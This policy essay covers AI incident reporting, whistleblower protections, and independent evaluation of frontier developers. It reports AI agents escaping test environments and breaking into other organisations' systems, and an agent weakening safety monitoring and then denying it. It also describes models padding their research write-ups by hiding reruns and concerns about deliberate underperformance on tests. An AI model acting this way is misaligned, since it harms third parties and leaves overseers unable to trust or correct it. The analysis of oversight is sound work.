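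If the protection also covers evidence found through the report, reporting costs the developer slightly less than staying silent. The developer still has a 20% chance of having to pay for its carelessness, so it has almost as much reason to prevent break-ins as before. A full waiver would also get the developer to report, but it would leave the payroll company uncompensated and remove most of the developer's financial reason to be careful.

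The wider protection is hard to administer because an investigator who has read a report can't easily prove that it didn't influence the search for other evidence. An agency may therefore need one team to read reports and another to investigate. Aviation largely avoids this problem by sending pilots' reports to NASA instead of the regulator.

A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, known as CIRCIA, also protects the report but not the conduct it describes. Courts can't admit a company's report as evidence, or documents that the company created solely to prepare it. Investigators and people suing the company can still obtain its ordinary records.

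### What existing schemes offer

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: exploitable flaws in a model, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of this information, all related to safety or security. For example, a member can use a competitor's warning to improve its safeguards, but not to make its product more attractive. The Forum designed the agreement to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

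According to the Frontier Model Forum, the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The claim is plausible because all the members benefit from blocking the same attackers, but it is weaker evidence that a member would tell competitors about its own agents' misconduct. The sharing agreement was over a year old when the attack on Hugging Face led AI companies to discover similar incidents they had missed.

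The Forum also wants lawmakers to ensure that sharing information with other companies doesn't trigger a duty to report it to the government. It argues that companies will otherwise share less. This is probably true, but the exemption could leave a regulator unaware of a danger that six competing companies had discussed. One compromise would be to exempt the conversation but still require companies to report any underlying incident that meets the legal definition.

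The Open Secure AI Alliance, formed in July 2026 by companies including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, has drafted rules for a newer scheme with broader aims, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential process for analysing incidents and near misses, which would focus on learning instead of blame. Members would have to report any incident in which an AI system accessed another organisation's systems without permission, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). This rule would apply even if the agent had believed it was in a simulation, so it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

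The draft sets these deadlines:

- notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and within 72 hours if customers' data has credibly been exposed
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days
- publish a preliminary report within 30 days, where appropriate
- describe progress on fixing the problem within 90 days

Secrecy under SAFE could last less than a month. The draft lets members hold back a public report for security, legal or investigative reasons, which protects them but also lets a reluctant company delay.

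SAFE's designers modelled it on the aviation system, but the draft has no formal safe harbour. TinyFish (2026), an AI company, notes other differences. Reports would go to the alliance itself, and as of August there was no working process for removing companies' names, though doing so was a stated principle. The draft also invites government agencies to take part as "non-controlling observers". The presence of an agency that can fine members might discourage candid reports.

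Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the proposal had met "very little pushback". But companies can easily support a reporting scheme before they have anything embarrassing to report. Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents escaped from tests and attacked other companies, are not members of the alliance.

SAFE was still a proposal in September 2026, and the alliance was still inviting comments on the draft (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*). THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reported on September 3 that the alliance had moved under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects. Nvidia stepped back so that no single company would steer the alliance, according to Techzine. The move may make competitors more willing to join, but it doesn't give the alliance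 power to stop regulators or courts from using a member's report.

California's SB 53 offers more secrecy by exempting developers' incident reports from the state's public records law, though officials can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report to bring a case. Anonymous public summaries may also offer limited protection, because only a few companies train models large enough to fall under the law. If a summary describes an attack on a website that hosts AI models, many readers will know which company was responsible.

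The table compares these schemes with the EU's rules.

| | Who receives the report | Does anyone remove the company's name? | Does the scheme waive enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Other members | The Forum's published brief doesn't specify | No |
| SAFE draft | The alliance | Planned, but with no working process as of August 2026 | No |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Only in public summaries | No |
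| EU | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No, but officials have a duty of confidentiality | No |

All four schemes limit publicity or the spread of sensitive information, but none removes the risk of fines or lawsuits. The EU's scheme gives developers the most reason to worry in one respect, because the AI Office both receives reports and enforces the law.

### Objections to protecting companies

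Critics worry that a safe harbour would excuse negligence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor", to give developers' other obligations force. Protecting only the report answers much of this objection, as the payroll example showed, but only if someone can prove what happened another way. If all the evidence is in the developer's own logs and nobody outside suspects anything, protecting evidence found through the report could amount to full immunity.

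Lawmakers can reduce that risk by requiring developers to keep their logs and by letting investigators demand those logs even if the company has reported the incident. SAFE's draft would require members to preserve prompts, records of what agents did, and the permissions the agents had. These rules make the protection less attractive to a guilty company, so lawmakers must choose between more reports and more accountability. For a minor incident, the information may be worth more than the fine, but that is harder to argue when victims have suffered serious losses.

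Secret reports also leave the public uninformed. A hospital choosing an AI agent can't avoid a careless developer if only the government knows the developer's record. Supporters of secrecy can reply that the hospital would learn nothing from a report that the developer never filed. But secrecy is justified only if it produces reports that developers would otherwise have withheld, and there is no direct evidence yet of how many such reports it produces in AI.

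Governments can publish some of what companies report and keep the rest confidential. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed that independent experts in academia and civil society receive key information and advise both developers and governments. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, prefer public disclosure through company filings, based on how AI affects a company's operations, customers or financial results. Investors would learn more about large commercial effects, but the filings might omit an agent's escape that cost the developer nothing. A regulator could also warn victims immediately and delay the public account until the developer has fixed the weakness.

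Another objection is that companies will report early just to gain immunity. Early reports are often useful even when the motive is self-interested, but a vague one could give the company immunity for facts it left out. Suppose a developer reports within a day that an agent entered another company's systems, and investigators later learn that managers had ignored three warnings. If the rule protects everything connected with the incident, the developer has immunity for ignoring warnings it didn't disclose.

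A better rule would protect only the facts that the developer reports, and let it add others within a set period, such as 60 days. The developer could then report before it knows everything, but would have to mention the ignored warnings to keep them from being used against it. The rule could also deny protection to a company that deliberately gives false information.

### Who can speak up under California law

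Employees often know about incidents that their company has not reported. A developer that expects one of them to tell the authorities has more reason to file a report itself. SB 53 therefore prohibits developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for raising concerns and from using contracts to silence them.

The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside safety evaluators, or the Office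 of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' own incident reports.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and give them monthly updates on any investigation. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. This standard helps employees because an employer can usually find another explanation for a dismissal.

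*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. The law covers only employees in risk-related jobs, which excludes, for example, a software engineer who finds evidence that an AI model has escaped while repairing a server. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for telling a government agency about a violation of the law. The main gap is for staff in other jobs who see a serious danger that isn't illegal.

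Protecting more employees can make a report much more likely. Suppose 40 employees know about an unreported incident, but only the eight who work on safety are protected. If each protected employee has a 5% chance of telling the authorities and each of the others has a 1% chance, there is a 52% chance that at least one will. If all 40 were protected, it would be 87%. These figures hold only if employees decide independently. In practice, they may all stay silent because they have seen the company punish a colleague or because each expects someone else to speak.

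### Federal and European rules

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector workers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that federal protections mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York's is an exception. An engineer who warns that a test environment is too weak to contain an agent may therefore have no protection if the weakness breaks no law.

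The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Unlike SB 53, it doesn't require the danger to be catastrophic. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar amendment to the annual defence bill that would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues support both proposals and argue that courts have applied the same standard to federal employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. A broader standard would lead to more mistaken warnings, but employees can report concerns to an agency privately, so a mistaken warning needn't ruin the company's reputation.

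The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors, former workers and job applicants as well as current employees, so it reaches more people than SB 53. The AI Office also has an online channel for anonymous reports. But because the directive protects people who report breaches of the law, it may not help someone who warns about a lawful but dangerous project.

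### How employees have used these protections

Public disputes suggest that fear of retaliation is reasonable, though the facts of most are contested. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, who says that xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to its leaders on safety. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the case can't show how well its protections work.

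Another dispute shows the limits of the law's list of recipients. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) reports that one of the three had been a point of contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. All three deny acting outside their jobs. Even if they are right, SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't protect conversations with outside evaluators. Employees at other companies may now be more cautious with the evaluators who check their company's claims.

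Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, found that many outside researchers also leave flaws in AI systems unreported, partly because they lack legal protection. The paper offers developers standard legal language that protects good-faith research. It also proposes a central office to pass reports to every affected company, since a researcher who finds a flaw in one model may not know which others share it.

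Some authorities are looking for whistleblowers. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an online portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The invitation named no company or investigation, so it isn't evidence that anyone had come forward. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish each year anonymised information about reports from covered employees. A low number of reports will be as hard to interpret as an absence of incident reports, partly because the law covers only some employees.

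## Verifying developers' claims independently

Employees may stay quiet about an incident even when the law protects them, and their company may leave it out of its reports. A regulator can also send someone to check the facts. Two field experiments, on tax returns in Denmark and factory pollution in India, measured how much checks improve the accuracy of reports.

### Tax returns in Denmark

In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately audited none of the others. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups a letter warning them of either a 50% or a 100% chance of an audit.

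The audits found that people rarely cheated on income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, also reported to the tax authority. An earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put the evasion rate at 0.3% for this income and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall rate was about 2%. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, the researchers concluded that evasion is low mainly because third-party reporting makes cheating difficult, and less because people are reluctant to cheat.

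Third-party reporting was not randomly assigned, so part of the gap could reflect differences between salaried people and business owners. But the randomised parts of the experiment support the same explanation. People who had been audited declared more income the following year, and the warning letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of an audit.

An employer's wage report is a good check because the employer keeps its own records and usually has no reason to help an employee cheat. Regulators can check some AI developers' claims the same way. A cloud company knows how much computing power a developer rented, and the owner of an attacked website has its own server logs. But usually only the developer has records of what its agents did during internal tests or how its staff use unreleased models. The Danish results suggest that regulators should be most doubtful of claims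 about activities like these.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years. They studied 473 plants and randomly chose about half for these changes:

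- The plant no longer chose its auditor, who was instead drawn at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technicians measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. The technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants responded by polluting less.

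Duflo and colleagues made all these changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. An AI regulator that copied only the random selection of auditors, for example, might get much less improvement.

AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as the Gujarat plants did. The developers' claims are also harder to recheck. A technician can check a plant's emissions by taking a second reading in the chimney, but no instrument can measure whether "the risk of catastrophe is low". A second team could still repeat some of an evaluator's tests, or read a random sample of the same logs and see whether it reaches the same conclusions.

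### What an outside evaluator can check

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim, and the developer usually keeps some control over the evidence.

| Claim | Access needed | What the developer may still control |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | The model, its written reasoning, and enough time and computing power to test it | The version supplied, the length of the test, and any internal scores |
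| How well safeguards work | Details of the safeguards and permission to attack them | Which safeguards the evaluator may attack, and which past failures it sees |
| Which incidents have happened | Complete logs of what agents did | Which logs exist and which ones it hands over |
| How staff use AI internally | Internal tools, usage data and interviews | Whom the evaluator meets and what it may publish |

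**Capabilities.** Tests can prove that a model has an ability, but proving that it lacks one is harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, basing this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

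When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. It did the work under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR's few tests might not have revealed false scores, although nothing here suggests that the scores were false. Models that deliberately underperform are a further difficulty, and detecting them requires separate technical tests.

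METR has also tried to get around the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, in order to find weaknesses. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack may fail either because the safeguard is strong or because the attackers had too little time.

**Incident logs.** In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company came across those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR.

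Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring if Claude reliably recognises such incidents. An evaluator could test this by hiding invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many Claude finds.

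Anthropic discovered its own mistake because it was preparing for an outside check. However, an evaluator that gets its transcripts from the developer can't easily tell whether any are missing, so a dishonest developer that found the extra transcripts could have left them out.

**Internal use.** In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this claim with access to non-public material and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

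METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought Anthropic had not made its case for it. A headline that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would have left out that criticism.

### METR's review of October 2026

METR's next review of this kind concerned misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. It supported this with several linked claims, including that its models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment would probably have shown up in its tests, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe.

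Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more material for some earlier reviews, such as its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic also supplied internal documents, written answers and staff interviews.

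METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims are. But once later models are capable enough to cause one, the conclusion has to rest on their aims and on the safeguards, where METR found the evidence much weaker.

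METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Such methods can give the right answer without providing much evidence for it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods would give a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A "low" verdict would then reduce the chance that the risk is high only to about 16%.

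Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in it was true. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. METR could tell readers to trust the monitoring less, but it could not show them how much less.

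Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none affected the conclusions. The review was critical of Anthropic, which is good evidence that the company did not use its veto to suppress unwelcome findings in this case. But evaluators may write more cautiously when a company can veto their work, even if it never does. If a company does veto a review, the public may never know that the review existed.

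### More access, and what stayed secret

Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic announced broader access on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

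On November 5, METR published two documents based on a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

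The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a developer can control without a veto. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because other experts can't check its interpretation against the same evidence.

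A second evaluator, or a government agency with a duty of confidentiality, could examine the evidence withheld from the public and publish only whether it agreed with METR. This would be the closest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

### Whether evaluators are independent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor away. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it checks. METR itself discloses connections that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit. It says that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works from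 a research centre that also hosts some of those staff.

Payment is less of a problem here than it was in Gujarat, but evaluators can depend on companies in other ways. AI companies have given METR free access to their models and tokens to run them, which METR uses in its research. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But an evaluator that needs a company's models to do its work still has something to lose by angering that company.

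METR's critical reviews count against the strongest version of Gyges's argument. An evaluator that Anthropic fully controlled would be very unlikely to call the company's main risk report inadequate. The reviews can't rule out weaker influence, such as METR giving Anthropic the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is ambiguous. The objection about authority stands whatever METR publishes, because METR can't order Anthropic to change anything.

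The Gujarat changes suggest a partial remedy. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer, pay evaluators from the common fund and assign them to developers. This would be difficult at first because few organisations can assess the most capable models. Choosing at random among three evaluators adds little independence if all three share offices and friends with the developers.

### How random checks change the incentive to report

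Because an auditor can examine only a sample of what a developer does, a regulator still needs the developer's own reports. Auditors who work from a sample are also much more likely to catch some kinds of misconduct than others.

Suppose a developer's agents carry out 1 million tasks in a month, and only the developer knows that some of them involved misconduct. Reporting it would cost the developer $4 million. If the developer doesn't report it and an auditor finds it, the developer will pay $20 million. Under the reporting condition given earlier, a developer that places no value on honesty will report only if the auditor has at least a 20% chance of finding the misconduct.

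The table shows the developer's expected penalty for silence if the auditor reads the records of randomly chosen tasks and always recognises any misconduct in them.

| Tasks involving misconduct | Auditor reads 2,000 records | Auditor reads 20,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| 10 | $400,000 | $3.7 million |
| 100 | $3.6 million | $17.3 million |
| 1,000 | $17.3 million | $20 million |

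If the sample contains 2,000 records, the developer will report misconduct that occurred in 1,000 tasks but not misconduct that occurred in 100. If it contains 20,000, the developer will report both. Even the larger sample gives the developer little reason to report a single break-in, although one break-in at a power company could matter more than 1,000 minor violations.

The auditor is much more likely to find the break-in if it knows where to look. If only 5,000 of the tasks gave an agent access to the internet, and the break-in must have happened during one of them, reading the records of 2,000 of those tasks gives a 40% chance of finding it. The expected penalty rises to $8 million, so the developer will report the break-in.

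But the auditor now depends on the developer's list of tasks with internet access. If the list leaves out the break-in, the auditor can read all 5,000 records and still miss it. Anthropic's first search had a gap of this kind, apparently by mistake. Verification still requires some candour from the developer about which records exist and what they cover. The auditor can check the list against records that are harder for the developer to alter, such as a cloud company's network logs. The law can also punish an incomplete list as severely as a hidden incident.

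A clean audit is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If there was a 30% chance that the developer was hiding a break-in, and the auditor had a 40% chance of finding it, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden break-in only to about 20%.

Random checks can also measure how much developers leave out. If auditors find 20 reportable incidents in random samples and the developers had already reported 5 of them, developers are probably reporting about a quarter of the incidents that auditors can recognise. A regulator could then interpret a year with few reports much more confidently. The sample must be random because auditors who look mainly where developers direct them will tend to find incidents that the developers were willing to disclose.

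Checks that developers don't know about will not make them more candid, just as an employer's secret logging will not make employees more candid. A regulator should therefore announce how many records it will examine, but not which ones.

### Which laws require outside checks

Of the three state laws on frontier AI described earlier, only Illinois's requires annual outside audits, and developers have until 2028 to comply. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to having independent evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself.

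Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53's approach "trust but verify" in a November 2026 report on putting the law into practice, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The state trusts developers to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, because developers have much of the expertise. Government bodies then have the power to check developers' claims. This approach is attractive because lawmakers don't have to write detailed safety rules that the technology may soon make obsolete.

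California still relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims, because it lacks a systematic way to check compliance. The Carnegie report argues that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The report also illustrates how few people work in this field. Since contributing to it, one member of its writing group has moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. A state that wants independent auditors will have to recruit many of them from the same small group, although these moves don't show that the report's advice was biased.

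On November 18, California proposed going further. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), new recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency call for the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, during development and after release. The recommendations would also expand incident reporting and allow the state to order a model shut down immediately in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

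Developers would not have to follow these recommendations unless lawmakers adopted them. Governor Gavin Newsom has already signed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Whether verification works will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors. Gujarat's audits were already compulsory before the experiment, but auditors reported that plants were within the limit when most were not. If California required verification but let each developer pick its verifier from the registry and negotiate the fee, it would recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Independence standards could forbid auditors from owning shares in a developer, but they would not stop developers from preferring auditors who tend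 to find little wrong.

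## Testing whether a model's account of itself can be trusted

Evaluators can ask a model what it can do, or give it a test and treat the score as its answer. As with people and companies, a wrong answer can come from ignorance or concealment, and researchers need separate experiments to study each.

### Predicting its own success

Researchers can check a model's opinion of its abilities by asking how likely it is to succeed at a task and then having it try. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) did this with single-step tasks, and every model overestimated its success rate. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked newer models about longer tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal. The table shows how far the average prediction exceeded the actual success rate for three of these models.

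| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

The models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

An evaluator could correct most of this error by subtracting each model's overestimate on the easier benchmark from its average prediction on the harder one. For all three models, the result would be within 3 points of the model's actual score. The correction has to be calculated separately for each model, because Qwen3.5-9B overestimated itself almost three times as much as GLM-5.2.

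A corrected average still doesn't show which tasks a model will fail. If a model predicts a 90% chance of success on every task and solves 60% of them, subtracting 30 points gives the right average but doesn't help anyone choose which tasks to give it. Its predictions help with that choice only if they are higher for tasks it can solve than for tasks it can't. Most models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* distinguished the two better than chance, but only the Claude models improved at it as their general abilities grew.

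The wording of the question matters too. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that the models' ratings of how much effort a task needed and how able they were to do it predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did. The advantage was greatest for open-source models and difficult tasks. An evaluator could therefore ask "How much effort will this take?" as well as "How confident are you?"

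Regulators worry most that a model will seem less capable than it is, and overconfidence is the opposite error. But these experiments gave the models no obvious reason to understate their abilities. A model that overrates its skill at ordinary tasks could still underperform on a hacking test if a high score would delay its release.

### Knowledge of its own workings

People usually know whether they are hungry without watching how much they eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own state that other people don't have. If a model has privileged access, asking it can reveal something an outside observer would miss. Otherwise, an observer with the same text could work out the answer equally well.

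A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has access to information about itself that outsiders lack. In one experiment, a model correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Later work found that the model was relying on cues in the text that anyone could use.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to rule out such cues by adding a pattern representing a known concept to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Lindsey then asked whether the model noticed anything. Claude models sometimes detected the change and named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best.

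Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could pass this test by noticing that something was unusual, without recognising that anyone had altered its activations. They added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) often mistook this for a change to their activations, even when told to distinguish the two. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly argues that models can detect a change without identifying its content. Singh and colleagues' result weakens Lindsey's interpretation but doesn't show that it is wrong about Claude, because they could not test the model Lindsey used, which nobody outside Anthropic can access.

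Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the researchers broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always guessing the most common label.

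The evidence that models have some limited self-knowledge is stronger for models that researchers have trained to report on themselves. In one study that Singh and colleagues discuss, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour. In another, researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions, and the models then reported those weights accurately. A model could do both without observing its own processing, for example by simulating what it would do. Such reports may still be good enough for an evaluator who only wants to predict the model's behaviour.

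A model's explanation of why it gave an answer deserves less trust. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in the prompt. Models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's reasoning includes everything that affected its answer. These omissions aren't necessarily deceptive, since people also give confident but mistaken reasons for their choices.

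### Reports of finished work

The research group Epoch AI found a case in which models had relevant information but their reports omitted it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on the specialised chips used to train AI, and asked them to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen.

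Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. But both models reported inflated results in their write-ups, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation.

If a method has no effect and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true score on average. Reporting only that run would make the method seem to improve scores when it doesn't.

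The transcripts show that both models had recognised the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all. Both models also played down how much their work drew on existing methods. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

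A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably encountered the human method in its training data. It searched the code for the method's name and based its solution on the method, then left this out of its write-up. In these cases, Epoch could compare the write-up with a record of the work. A reader with only the write-up would have found few false statements but still drawn the wrong conclusion.

A model's report can also be false. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied doing so.

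### Separating ignorance from dishonesty

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used the MASK benchmark to score accuracy and honesty separately. The researchers first asked a model a neutral question to establish what it "believed". They then asked about the same fact in a situation that gave it a reason to lie. Accuracy is how often the first answer was true, and honesty is how often the second answer matched the first.

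| Model | Accuracy | Honesty under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 85% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 56% |

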